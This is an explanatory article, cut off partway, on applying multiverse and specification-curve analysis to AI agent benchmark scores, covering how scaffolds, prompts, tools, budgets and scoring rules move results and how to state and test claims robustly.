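# Multiverse analysis of claims about what AI agents can do

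## What an agent score contains, and what a multiverse analysis does

Multiverse analysis measures how much a result depends on choices that researchers could defensibly have made differently. They repeat the analysis under every defensible combination of those choices and report all the results. Psychologists developed the method in the mid-2010s, after a series of published findings failed to hold up. The method also suits claims about AI agents, because a benchmark score (the share of a fixed set of tasks that an agent completes) depends on a good deal besides the model being tested.

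An agent is a language model run in a loop so that it can use tools and act over many steps. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the prompts, the tools, any memory and the stopping rules. Many papers call it a "harness".

### One task, from prompt to grade

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems in which agents repair faults in existing software projects. In an invented problem of this kind, a user has reported that a calendar library accepts 30 February as a valid date, and the agent has to fix the fault.

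The scaffold starts a container, an isolated computing environment with the project's code inside, and sends the model a prompt. The prompt contains the bug report, some general instructions and a description of two tools, one that runs a command in the container and one that replaces a passage in a file. The model replies with a tool call, such as a search for the word "February". The scaffold runs the search, appends the output to the conversation and sends the full conversation back to the model. Over the next turns the model opens the file that checks dates, writes a four-line script that reproduces the bug, edits the check and runs the script again. After eleven turns it calls the scaffold's submit command. The scorer then copies the changed file into a clean container and runs tests that the model never saw. These include some that failed before the repair and some that already passed,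 and all of them should pass now. The scorer records a 1 if they all pass and a 0 otherwise.

The same model could easily have scored 0. Without the file-editing tool, it would have had to edit through shell commands, where a misplaced quotation mark can ruin the file. With a limit of eight turns, the scaffold might have stopped the run after the edit but before the check, leaving any mistake in the edit uncorrected. The task would also have scored 0 if the repaired library had rejected 30 February with one type of error and the hidden tests had required another, though a human reviewer might well have accepted the repair.

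Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the AI companies, ranks the scaffold as the most influential choice in setting up an agent benchmark. It also lists less obvious factors. Evaluation libraries differ in their default temperature, the setting for how random the model's outputs are. Some of the companies that host open models cut responses off early or return errors, so an evaluator who counts errors as failures lowers the model's score for the host's faults. The number of tasks can also vary. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of trouble with infrastructure. A model that solved 300 of those 477 would score 62.9%, or 60.0% if the 23 missing problems counted as failures.

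A specification is one complete set of choices, from the scaffold and prompt to the scoring rule and statistical model. A score depends on both the AI model and the specification.

### Pass rate and standard error

The pass rate is the number of tasks solved divided by the number attempted. An agent that solves 20 of 50 tasks has a pass rate of 40%. Its standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate the evaluator would find with an unlimited supply of similar tasks, is

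√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the pass rate and n the number of tasks. Here that gives √(0.4 × 0.6/50) = 0.069, or about 7 percentage points. The usual 95% range, about two standard errors either way, runs from 26% to 54%. More tasks narrow it slowly: it takes 200 of them to bring the standard error down to 3.5 points. The formula also assumes one run per task and tasks that are independent of one another, so fifty problems taken from five projects may carry less information than n = 50 implies.

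Part of the uncertainty comes from the model, which can produce different outputs when someone runs the same specification again. The resulting change in the score is called rerun variation. Epoch AI tested the open model gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice questions, and got average scores from 74% to 80%. It did not consider the differences statistically significant with so few questions, and it saw about as much variation even with a single implementation.

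The formula for the standard error uses only p and n, so the error bar doesn't show how much the score depends on the scaffold, the turn limit or the scoring rule. Even if a different scaffold would have raised the agent's score from 40% to 55%, the standard error would still be 7 points.

### Researcher degrees of freedom and forking paths

Psychologists encountered the same gap between the error bar and the real uncertainty. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) called the decisions that a study leaves open "researcher degrees of freedom": whether to collect more data, which observations to exclude, which conditions to compare, and which measures to combine. To show what such decisions can do, they played either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or a control song to 20 undergraduates. Using real data and a legitimate test, they found that the Beatles group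 was nearly a year and a half younger by date of birth (p = 0.040). The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if no effect exists, and psychologists conventionally call a result significant when it is below 0.05.

The same paper reports 15,000 simulated experiments with no true effect. A researcher who runs one planned test gets a false positive 5% of the time. This rises to 9.5% if the researcher measures two correlated outcomes and reports whichever one, or their average, gives a significant result. It reaches 61% if the researcher can also collect ten more observations per group when the first test isn't significant, control for gender, and drop one of three conditions. Researchers who evaluate agents have similar freedoms, such as trying a second scoring rule, adding a few runs after a poor result, or dropping a handful of tasks as "broken".

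This problem can arise even when nobody tries several analyses and picks the best. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) imagine a researcher who expects Democrats to do better on a mathematics problem about health care and Republicans to do better on one about the military. The researcher could explain a pattern found only among men by saying that men are more ideological, or one found only among women by saying that women are more sensitive to context. Either way, the researcher runs a single test and truthfully reports it as the only one, but different data would have led to a different test. In Gelman and Loken's notation, the reported statistic is T(y; φ(y)), where the choice of analysis φ depends on the data y, but an ordinary p-value is calculated as if it were T(y; φ), with φ fixed in advance.

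Agent evaluators can do this in good faith. For example, an evaluator sees a surprisingly low score, opens the logs, finds that a tool crashed on six tasks, repairs it and reruns those tasks. That is sensible, but if a rival model's score looked about right, nobody opened its logs, and any crashes there still affect its score. Gelman and Loken add that forking paths matter much less when the true differences are large and the measurements are precise. If one agent solves 80% of a large task set and another solves 10%, the gap is probably not due to an exclusion rule.

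Studies that give one dataset to many analysts show how much results vary in practice. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest sample of published claims. For each of 100 published studies, at least five independent analysts received the original data and one claim to examine. The 457 analysts produced 504 re-analyses, of which 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or an inconclusive one, and 2% found the opposite. Only 34% of the new effect size estimates lay within 0.05 standard deviations of the published one. Agreement was not visibly higher for studies with large samples or for analysts who rated their own expertise highly. The project left out studies whose data it could not obtain or whose published numbers it could not reproduce, so its results may overstate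 how robust the literature is.

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams test whether immigration lowers public support for social policies. The teams reported effects from strongly negative to strongly positive, and their recorded choices explained very little of that spread. A method that begins by listing choices may therefore miss much of what makes results vary.

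### Multiverse analysis and the specification curve

Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, proposed that researchers take every reasonable path through their data and show where each one ends. Their test case was a published claim that single women are less religious at the fertile point of their cycle and women in relationships more so. The raw material of the first study was questionnaire answers from 275 women. Before any test could run, somebody had to turn those answers into categories:

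- which days of the cycle count as high or low fertility (five versions, all from papers by the same research group)
- how to estimate the start of the next period (two)
- whether a woman who is "dating or involved with only one partner" is single, in a relationship, or best left out (three)
- whether to exclude women with irregular cycles (three), and women unsure of their dates (two)

That makes 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. Sixty of them are internally inconsistent, which leaves 120 datasets from one set of questionnaires. The original researchers had built one of the 120 and found p = 0.012. Steegen and colleagues ran the same test on all 120, and 7 gave a significant result.

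In the second study, with 502 women, knowing which choices changed the result was more useful than counting the significant results. The claimed effect on social political attitudes was almost always significant if "dating" women were classed as single, and never if they were classed as being in a relationship. The analysis therefore identified an ambiguity that researchers could remove with a better-worded questionnaire item. Preregistration, which means committing to an analysis before seeing the data, would not have revealed the ambiguity, because a preregistered analysis still follows only one path. Steegen and colleagues set no threshold for calling a result robust, and they concede that the list of options is subjective, since someone has to judge which ones are reasonable.

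At about the same time, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) described a closely related method in *Specification Curve*. The researcher lists the specifications that are justified in theory, statistically valid and not duplicates, then plots their estimates from smallest to largest. Marks below each estimate show the choices behind it, so a reader can check whether, for instance, all the negative estimates share an exclusion rule. According to FORRT's *Specification Curve Analysis*, a reference entry for students of open science, the method differs from multiverse analysis in this style of plot and in its use of inferential statistics, which here means a joint test of all the results.

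Machine learning researchers took up the idea a few years later. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, suggested using it for hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training. Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, then applied it to a disputed comparison of two training algorithms and found that which one performed better depended almost entirely on the learning rate. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, used it to study the fairness of models that predict who has public health insurance.

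### Run choices and analysis choices

Steegen and colleagues built all 120 datasets from the same questionnaires, so the 119 extra analyses required no new data and little computing time. Their method dealt only with data processing, but the idea can also apply to data collection, which matters a great deal for agents. The guide *Multicurious* (Short and colleagues, 2026) counts data collection among the stages at which researchers make discretionary choices.

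The evaluator makes analysis choices after the runs. These include the scoring rule, whether to exclude faulty tasks, how to weight tasks and which curve to fit to the results. The evaluator can compute the alternatives from saved logs. Run choices, such as the scaffold, prompt, tools, token budget and hardware, can change what the agent does. (Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.) Each alternative needs new runs, because the log of a run with one scaffold does not show what the agent would have done with another.

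Suppose an evaluator compares two models on 50 tasks, using two scaffolds, two token budgets and three scoring rules. That makes 12 specifications, but the same runs can be scored under all three rules, so the evaluator needs only 400 runs (4 combinations of scaffold and budget × 2 models × 50 tasks). Adding a fourth scoring rule would raise the total to 16 specifications with no new runs, while adding a third scaffold instead would raise it to 18 and require 200 more runs.

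Whether something counts as an analysis choice depends partly on what the evaluator saved. A new scoring rule that inspects the repaired files is an analysis choice only if the files still exist. A smaller token budget can sometimes be an analysis choice too, because the evaluator can cut off the log of a longer run at the smaller budget, but this works only if the model had no information about its budget from the prompt or scaffold.

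The study by Simson and colleagues varied both kinds of choice. Nine decisions about data and model design gave 61,440 combinations, and the researchers trained a model for each. Three decisions about evaluation gave 28 combinations, which they applied to the models' existing predictions. On a fairness metric that runs from 0 to 1, changing only the evaluation could move the score by at least 0.9 for 94.5% of the models. The researchers strongly discourage some of the options they included, such as leaving small racial groups out of the test data, so the figure is better evidence of how far someone determined to manipulate the score could move it than of how much careful evaluators would disagree.

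New runs cost money. Bell and colleagues, whose project used small image classifiers and similar models, spent 1,138 hours of GPU time, or about $775. New runs also add chance variation. Rerunning the same code on the same questionnaire data returns the same number, but rerunning the same agent on the same task may change its score from 1 to 0. If the evaluator changes the scaffold and the pass rate on 50 tasks rises from 40% to 46%, the difference is three tasks, and rerun variation could account for some or all of them. Even if every scaffold had the same true pass rate, the measured scores would form a rising curve when sorted by size. To separate the scaffold's effect from chance, the evaluator has to run the same specification several times, which leaves less of the budget for testing alternatives.

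## Stating the claim and choosing which specifications to include

"Model A scores 60%" can express several claims, which require different specifications and calculations. The evaluator has to decide which claim to test before choosing scaffolds or budgets.

### What "model A scores 60%" can mean

The claim may be about the model, or about the model together with its scaffold. A company choosing a coding agent wants to know how well the whole product works, including how consistently it succeeds, so it needs results from the product's own scaffold. A researcher asking whether a new model handles long tasks better than its predecessor is interested in the model, so the scaffold is one more choice that could reasonably have been different.

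Results for the two can differ. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that three models scored 89.3, 93.2 and 97.5 out of 100 with a production scaffold, but all scored 0.832 on a scale from 0 to 1 with a partly stripped-down one. The size of the drop means little, because the production scores come from only ten tasks and the paper used a different measure in each condition. But the ranking disappeared, and three different models are unlikely to match to the third decimal place by chance, so the set-up probably determined that score more than the models did.

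Whichever object the claim is about, it can describe an average, an order, a possibility or an impossibility.

| Claim | Example | Summary it needs | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | "A solves about 60% of these tasks" | Median and spread across specifications | A wide spread, or a median that depends on which options the evaluator happened to list |
| Order | "A is better than B" | Paired differences: A's score minus B's under each specification | Differences that change sign |
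| Possibility | "A can do this task" | One valid success | Evidence that the success was not genuine, such as a leaked answer |
| Impossibility | "A cannot do this task" | The highest credible result | One better specification under which A succeeds |

Suppose model A scores 60, 55, 47, 42 and 31% under five specifications, and model B scores 56, 52, 44, 45 and 27% under the same five. The 60% is accurate, but it comes from A's most favourable specification. A's median is 47%, and its scores span 29 points. B's scores also span 29 points, so a reader who saw only the two ranges would think the models impossible to rank. The paired differences are +4, +3, +3, −3 and +4. A leads under four of the five specifications, and the choice of specification changes the scores far more than it changes the gap between the models. A dominance claim says that one model is at least as good as another under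 every specification considered and better under some. These results don't support that claim for A, because B leads under the fourth specification.

One valid success is enough to establish a possibility claim, even if the agent fails under other specifications. The claim should include the number of attempts, because an agent that can do a task may still fail at it most of the time. For example, an agent that succeeds on 10% of independent attempts has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

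An impossibility claim about a model is a rule-out claim, meaning a claim that the model cannot do something, or stays below a threshold, under any realistic elicitation (the effort made to get its best performance on a task). A's median of 47% is irrelevant to such a claim, because a poor score with a weak scaffold is weak evidence of what a determined user could achieve. The evaluator needs A's highest score, 60%, adjusted down somewhat because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. The evaluator also needs grounds for thinking that no better specification is missing.

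Claims about averages also require deciding how much weight each specification should get. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* describes a many-analyst study as a multiverse weighted by how often analysts make each choice. Counting every combination in a grid once also assigns weights, but they depend on which options are listed rather than on how often people use them. If nine in ten users run a model in its developer's scaffold, a grid with five scaffolds still gives that scaffold a fifth of the weight. An evaluator who wants to say what users typically get should weight the specifications by use, or at least state that the median describes the grid rather than typical use.

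### Listing the choices

Short, Inceler and colleagues (2025), in *The Systematic Multiverse Analysis Registration Tool for defining multiverse analyses*, present a web tool that takes researchers through this work in a fixed order. They designed it for data analysis, but the order suits agent evaluations too:

1. State the scope, meaning which kinds of choice will vary and which will stay fixed.
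2. Say where the options will come from: published evaluations, expert opinion, or several people working independently.
3. List every choice and every option within that scope, including options that look bad and choices with only one option.
4. Mark each option as defensible or not, and write down why.
5. Combine the defensible options and delete the combinations that make no sense.
6. Count how often each option appears in the specifications that remain.

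If the evaluator lists the options before judging them, a reader who notices that a well-known scaffold is missing can check whether the evaluator rejected it or never thought of it. The count at the end shows whether the grid is lopsided. For example, a scaffold may offer three ways of compressing old messages once the conversation outgrows the model's context window (the amount of text it can read at once). With a small token budget, the conversation never gets that long, so the three specifications are effectively the same one, which is counted three times.

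For agents, the list should cover at least these choices:

| Choice | Typical alternatives | Run or analysis choice |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Minimal loop; the benchmark's own; the developer's own | Run |
| Prompt wording | Paraphrases; with or without a worked example | Run |
| Tools | Shell only; shell and file editor; live web or saved pages | Run |
| Token and time limits | 200,000 or 2 million tokens; 20 or 200 steps | Run, though a longer log can sometimes stand in for a smaller limit |
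| Reasoning effort | Low, high or maximum setting | Run |
| Number of attempts | One; any success in five; the agent picks one of five to submit | Run, or analysis if the evaluator saved enough attempts |
| Simulated user | Which model plays the customer, and how much it volunteers | Run |
| Hardware and environment | Memory, processor, operating system, network access | Run |
| Task subset | All tasks; only those published after the model's training | Analysis, if the agent attempted all of them |
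| Exclusions | Count crashes and unreadable answers as failures, or drop them | Analysis |
| Scorer | Hidden tests; a judge model; human reviewers; partial credit | Analysis, if the outputs still exist |

A single row can cover several choices. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes those within the scaffold row. BFCL, a benchmark of tool calling, uses a prompt of about 200 words that fixes only the output format. The prompt in smolagents, a general-purpose scaffold, is about 2,000 words long and includes worked examples and a planning procedure. Scaffolds also differ in how they record earlier steps and in what they discard when the record grows too long. The route to the model matters too, since a request that succeeds through OpenAI's own interface may fail through Microsoft's Azure service because of a content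 filter.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) uses 18 specifications to examine whether scaffolds change how safely models behave. These are every combination of three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models and two ways of handling answers that the scoring software could not read (counting them as unsafe or excluding them). The paper separately reports a wider set of 384 specifications, which it labels exploratory.

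### Deciding whether alternatives are equivalent

A complete list of options will include some that don't belong in the same analysis. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) complain that published multiverse analyses rarely explain why their alternatives are equally reasonable. For each choice, they ask whether there is any reason, before seeing the results, to expect the options to give different answers, and they discuss three such reasons.

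One option may measure the thing of interest less well than another. For example, a study of adolescents' well-being included more than 15,000 shortened versions of its questionnaires. One full questionnaire had 25 items and a reliability of about 0.80, so about 80% of the variation in its scores was signal. A single item from that questionnaire had a reliability of about 0.14.

The options may also estimate different effects. If inflammation causes depression partly by causing pain, an analysis that controls for pain estimates only the remaining, direct effect instead of the total effect, so analyses with and without that control aren't robustness checks on each other.

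Finally, one option may be much less precise than another. A pass rate from 50 tasks has about three times the standard error of one from 500, so results from the smaller set will vary more even if nothing else differs.

If none of this applies, Del Giudice and Gangestad call the choice Type E (equivalent), and all its options can go into one multiverse. In a Type N (non-equivalent) choice, some options are better justified than others, so the researcher keeps the better ones and analyses any others separately. In a Type U (uncertainty) choice, the options may well differ, but nobody knows which is better. The researcher should analyse these options separately too, because their results are expected to differ and pooling them would present a real disagreement as noise. The researcher should also call these analyses exploratory.

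Two paraphrases of the same instructions are a clear Type E choice for an agent evaluation. Both contain the same information, and there is no reason to expect either to work better, so both belong in the grid. This reasoning would not hold if one of them included a worked example of a tool call.

How strictly the scaffold reads the model's tool calls is usually Type N. Some models write each call as structured text, and a stray comma can make it invalid. A strict parser (the code that reads the call) records a failure, while a permissive one repairs the call and carries on. The evaluator can't classify a choice like this without knowing the claim. The permissive parser is better for measuring whether the model picks sensible actions, but the strict one is right for a claim about a product whose software rejects malformed calls.

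This matters most when the choice is between a minimal scaffold and the developer's own. For a rule-out claim, the choice is Type N because the developer has probably put more work into getting good performance from the model, so a failure with the minimal scaffold is weak evidence of inability. For the claim that A is better than B, the two options estimate different effects. Running each model in its own developer's scaffold compares two products, whereas running both in the same minimal scaffold compares two models under one condition. There is also a Type U problem, because evaluators rarely know whether a given minimal scaffold suits one model better than the other. The sensible course is to run two analyses and report them side by side.

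The tool from Short and colleagues includes an optional step that uses data to test whether specifications are equivalent. The researcher sets a criterion and a threshold, tries every specification on a small part of the data or on simulated data, and keeps those that meet the threshold. An agent evaluator could run each scaffold on twenty spare tasks and keep those that correctly parse at least 98% of the model's tool calls. The criterion has to be something other than the result of interest, because an evaluator who used the gap between A and B could discard a scaffold for favouring the wrong model.

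### Padding the grid, and what preregistration can do

A few poor options can affect most of the specifications. Five decisions with two options each produce 32 specifications. Del Giudice and Gangestad point out that if only one option per decision is well justified, just one specification in 32, or 3%, contains no poor option. With three options per decision, and still only one well justified, the share falls to 0.4%.

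As a demonstration, they also simulated 300 people in whom inflammation had a true standardised effect of 0.20 on depression, then mechanically combined 19 measures of inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers. The median estimate across the 1,216 specifications was 0.01, and only 27% of the estimates were significant, some with the wrong sign. Most readers would have concluded that inflammation had no effect. Applying their own test to each choice left the researchers with two separate multiverses of six specifications, one for each of two causal assumptions that they could not decide between.

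The same thing can happen with agents. Suppose model A beats model B by about 10 points under two sound scaffolds, each tested with three token budgets. An evaluator adds three scaffolds that parse most tool calls incorrectly, so both models score near zero under them. The grid grows from 6 specifications to 15, the median difference falls from 10 points to about zero, and A now clearly leads in only 40% of specifications. This result is more misleading because the larger grid looks more thorough. Padding the grid with several near-copies of the scaffold that suits A best can instead exaggerate A's lead.

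Padding affects medians and proportions but not the summaries for the other two kinds of claim, because poor specifications can't erase a valid success or lower the highest result. A developer making a rule-out claim, who wants to show that a model is below a threshold, gains nothing by adding weak scaffolds but may gain a lot by leaving out the strongest one. Readers should therefore check comparisons for unjustified options and rule-out claims for missing ones.

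Preregistration helps keep evaluators from choosing specifications to suit the result. If the evaluator publishes the list of options, with reasons, before the main runs, nobody can quietly add three bad scaffolds after seeing that A is ahead, or drop the one with the worrying score. The plan should also fix the weights and the summary, so that the evaluator can't later switch from a median to a maximum. New scaffolds and model versions may appear before the last run, so the plan needs a rule for additions, such as dating them and reporting them apart from the original grid.

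An evaluator can, however, preregister a padded grid as easily as a good one. Giving reasons for each option does more to prevent padding, because a critic can dispute them one by one. Del Giudice and Gangestad also allow some checks after the data arrive, provided that these don't involve the outcome. In an agent evaluation, for example, an evaluator can legitimately exclude a scaffold that crashed on a third of the tasks for both models, but should report the exclusion and the reason for it.

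### Choices that fixed lists miss

Even a careful list includes only the specifications its author thought of. The best evidence on how much such lists leave out comes from studies that use AI agents as data analysts. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) gave each agent a dataset, a hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, and left the rest of the analysis to the agent. The study used three datasets, four models and five personas, which ranged from a sceptic to an analyst told to find support for the hypothesis. A separate AI auditor passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs.

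The approved analyses still reached different conclusions, in one dataset even about the direction of the effect. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical persona and the persona most intent on confirming it. Auditing reduced this difference but did not eliminate it.

*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) re-examined 207 of these analyses, all by one model and all on whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Bertran's team had sorted the agents' decisions into 21 fixed categories, but 33% of the 1,120 recorded items fitted none of them. *ForkSCOPE* added scripts from 19 human teams, then used language models to extract each decision from the code and group the alternatives. It found 317 points at which analyses diverged. Of the most frequently used decision points, 60% had no counterpart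 in the original study's curated list. About 7–9% of decisions appeared in the code but not in the written report.

Most of the 317 decision points don't matter much. Only 17 met the researchers' test for being both common (reached by at least a quarter of the analyses) and contested. The total is also unstable, since repeated runs of the grouping step on identical input gave between about 281 and 317, and the method tends to split decision points rather than merge them. The frequently reached decision points are more stable. All 40 that more than ten analyses reached in one build reappeared in another. These results come from one dataset, and the share of unreported decisions roughly doubled when the researchers switched the model that read the code.

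In that dataset, the choice most strongly associated with the final verdict was how the analyst computed standard errors. This choice is easy to forget, and it also mattered in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. The paper's first specification curve used ordinary standard errors throughout, and correcting this changed 13 of its 54 comparisons from non-significant to significant. Varying the three choices in the grid would not have revealed the problem.

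An analyst's expectations can shape the list too. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing beliefs about immigration and welfare but told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. The two groups got nearly identical results in the first of ten rounds, then diverged as each explored choices that favoured its own view. Their final selections widened the gap further. Bertran's team had found that beliefs had only modest effects when agents weren't told to seek confirmation. The ten rounds of search may explain the difference, because they gave agents more chances to act on their beliefs.

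Miao's team kept 4,392 specifications that passed an AI review and used them to ask how unusual a published result is. For a reported result t₀, they define the m-value as

m = 2 × min{Pr(T ≤ t₀), Pr(T ≥ t₀)}

where T is the result of a specification drawn at random from the set. Of the results that human teams had reported on the immigration question, 13.5% had m below 0.05, against the 5% one would expect from random draws. An evaluator could calculate the same figure for a developer's published benchmark score. It always depends on the set of specifications, though, and AI agents with shared habits may produce a set with shared gaps.

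These studies deal mainly with analysis choices, and the evidence on run choices is more anecdotal. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes a test of which cloud service agents prefer when the prompt names none. The agent chose Azure, but the test ran under the user name "azureuser", which appeared in every file path, so the evaluators couldn't tell what the agent would have chosen without that cue. In another test with identical prompts, several models wrote .NET programs on Windows and Python or Node.js programs on Linux. The article gives no sample sizes, so these cases are best treated as suggestions for the list.

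Researchers can find forgotten choices by giving the written claim to several colleagues or AI agents, having each build the evaluation independently, and comparing the code. Any setting that differs between implementations goes on the list. For the environment, Microsoft recommends saving each result with a manifest that records the operating system and the versions of the model, scaffold and tools.

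### One standard scaffold for everyone

Zhu, Sun and colleagues propose removing the variation instead, by having everyone who compares models use the same scaffold and the same kind of controlled environment, while each benchmark keeps its own tasks, tools and success criteria. Differences in score would then come from the models. They liken this to comparing wings in a wind tunnel at constant air density, temperature and speed, and to testing graphics cards on identical computers.

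Zhu and colleagues have good answers to the objections to a standard scaffold. Product developers could keep improving their own scaffolds, because the standard would apply only to comparisons of models. Claude Code or Codex would be a poor standard, since each company tunes its product to its own model, and a rival's score would partly reflect how well that model copes with software designed for another. To keep the standard current, Zhu and colleagues would issue numbered versions and forbid direct comparisons between scores from different versions. A fixed scaffold would also prevent evaluators from choosing a scaffold after seeing the results and leave more money for repeated runs.

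Some data support the proposal. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a benchmark of command-line tasks whose developers run every model in one scaffold, Terminus 2, while outsiders can submit results from any scaffold. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) used these results to estimate the ability of 38 models, once from the Terminus 2 runs alone and once from all 112 combinations of model and scaffold. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.974. Across the eight scientific environments in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), the choice of model also had the largest influence on performance, and the scaffold accounted for less of the variance.

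That correlation is less decisive than it looks. The full dataset includes the Terminus 2 runs, and it has only about three scaffolds per model, which the paper gives as a possible reason for the high correlation. Even a correlation of 0.974 leaves a typical error of √(1 − 0.974²) = 0.23 standard deviations of ability. That matters little when comparing a strong model with a weak one, but it could easily reverse the order of two neighbours on a leaderboard, which are the models people mostly argue about. The study of AI scientists compared only two general types of scaffold.

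*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a trial of the standard by some of the same researchers, gives more reason for doubt. It moved seven benchmarks to a shared scaffold and tested 15 models. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, GPT-4o had originally beaten the older GPT-3.5 Turbo by 61.2% to 20.0%. With the shared scaffold, GPT-3.5 Turbo won by 55.7% to 28.7%. On the airline tasks, GPT-4o stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 24 points to 6. These are old models, and the original figures come from the benchmark's own reports, so other conditions may have changed along with the scaffold. However, *UniACE*'s reading of the logs does point to the scaffold, because GPT-4o's wordier replies more often delayed its tool calls or broke the expected format. *UniACE* concludes that a score describes a whole configuration, and that a shared scaffold makes its own influence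 explicit but does not remove it.

A standard scaffold gives every model the same conditions, but those conditions may suit some models better than others. Testing each model with a range of scaffolds, while holding everything else constant, shows whether the comparison between models depends on the scaffold. A single standard scaffold is not enough to support a claim that rules out a capability, because people who want to misuse a model are free to use a better one.

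An evaluator can use a standard scaffold and also vary the scaffold by including the standard one in every grid, which gives studies a common reference point, and adding one or two other sound scaffolds. These should differ from the standard one in ways likely to matter, such as the format of tool calls. If model A leads model B under all of them, the claim can be about the models, but if the order reverses, the evaluator has to specify the scaffold in the claim.

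## How much scaffolds, prompts, tools and hardware have moved scores

Evaluators can rarely vary every run choice, so it helps to know which ones have changed scores most in earlier studies. Most of the evidence concerns scaffolds, and it looks contradictory. Some studies report that a new scaffold changes the same model's score by 25 points or more, while others find almost no change.

### Large differences between scaffolds

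GAIA is a benchmark of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7) on it, each in three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls in a plain loop. Planner-Actor-Rater divides the work among three roles, one of which reviews progress. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without tools and then carries it out in a fresh conversation. Each model attempted 53 easier and 86 harder questions three times in each scaffold. Starace preregistered the hypotheses.

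The largest gap between scaffolds was 28 points, with Opus scoring 56% in ReAct and 84% in Planner-Actor-Rater on the harder questions. These scores exclude attempts that crashed because Anthropic's servers returned an error code that the company's published software library couldn't read. Most of the crashes occurred in the two structured scaffolds, where Opus completed only about 80% of its attempts at the harder questions. Counting the crashes as failures, which is an analysis choice, halves Planner-Actor-Rater's advantage to 14 points (95% interval 6 to 22). That is close to a lower bound, since it assumes Opus would have failed every attempt it couldn't finish. The 28 points may be too high if the crashes happened on harder questions than average.

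The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct could operate a web browser, while the two structured scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so any comparison with ReAct mixes the effect of the loop's design with that of the tools. In Starace's regression, the two structured scaffolds raised Opus's log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), by nearly the same amount (1.20 and 1.29). We would expect this if their shared tools caused much of the increase, but it doesn't prove that they did.

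With crashes counted as failures, Haiku and Gemini varied more across scaffolds than Opus did. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 20 points for Haiku, 17 for Gemini, 14 for Opus, 10 for Sonnet and 6 for GPT-5.5. Starace treats GPT-5.5 as borderline because the interval for its gap excludes zero. But the best score minus the worst can never be negative, so this interval tends to lie above zero even when the scaffolds are equally good. Comparing two scaffolds directly is more informative. GPT-5.5 scored 1.6 points higher in Planner-Actor-Rater than in ReAct, with an interval that includes zero.

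Even larger gaps appear on CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 tasks in which agents reproduce results from scientific code. Princeton's leaderboard page for *Claude Code*, Anthropic's coding scaffold, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 77.8%. According to Synopticon Research's *Harness Effect* (2026), the same model scored 35.6 points (16 tasks) lower in CORE-Agent, a generic scaffold from Princeton. The gap was 24.4 points for Sonnet 4.5 and 17.8 for Sonnet 4. Treating each pair of scores as independent samples gives the gap a rough 95% interval of 17 to 54 points for Opus 4.5 and −2 to 37 for Sonnet 4.

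Several coding benchmarks from 2026 compare many scaffolds at once:

- *Harness-Bench* (2026) now has 300 tasks and seven scaffolds. In an earlier version with 106 tasks, six scaffolds running the same models spanned 23.8 points on a graded score.
- *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tested seven scaffolds and three models on software repair, with the same prompts and time budgets. The choice of scaffold moved scores by up to 27.4 points, against 29.4 for the choice of model, according to *Doc2Harness* (2026).
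- Korolev (2026), in *Fryday #8*, describes a test of ten scaffolds on SWE-bench Pro. GLM-5.2 ranged from 23.2% to 52.4%, and the smaller Gemma 4 26B-A4B from 15.2% to 36.0%. The scaffolds' rankings on different models had a correlation of −0.05, so a scaffold that suited one model was no more likely than any other to suit another. This is a second-hand account without a sample size or intervals, and it deserves less weight than the others.

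Epoch AI's June 2025 review of SWE-bench Verified found that a good scaffold could raise performance by up to 20%, according to Future AGI, a company that blogs about agent evaluation. Epoch's example was Claude 3.7, whose score rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold. If both scores cover all 500 tasks, the interval for that 7.9-point gain is roughly 2 to 14 points.

### Comparing a change of scaffold with a rerun

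Many of these figures come from a single run of each model in each scaffold, so some of the gaps may be due to variation between runs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study in which scores from ten runs of an unchanged set-up on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

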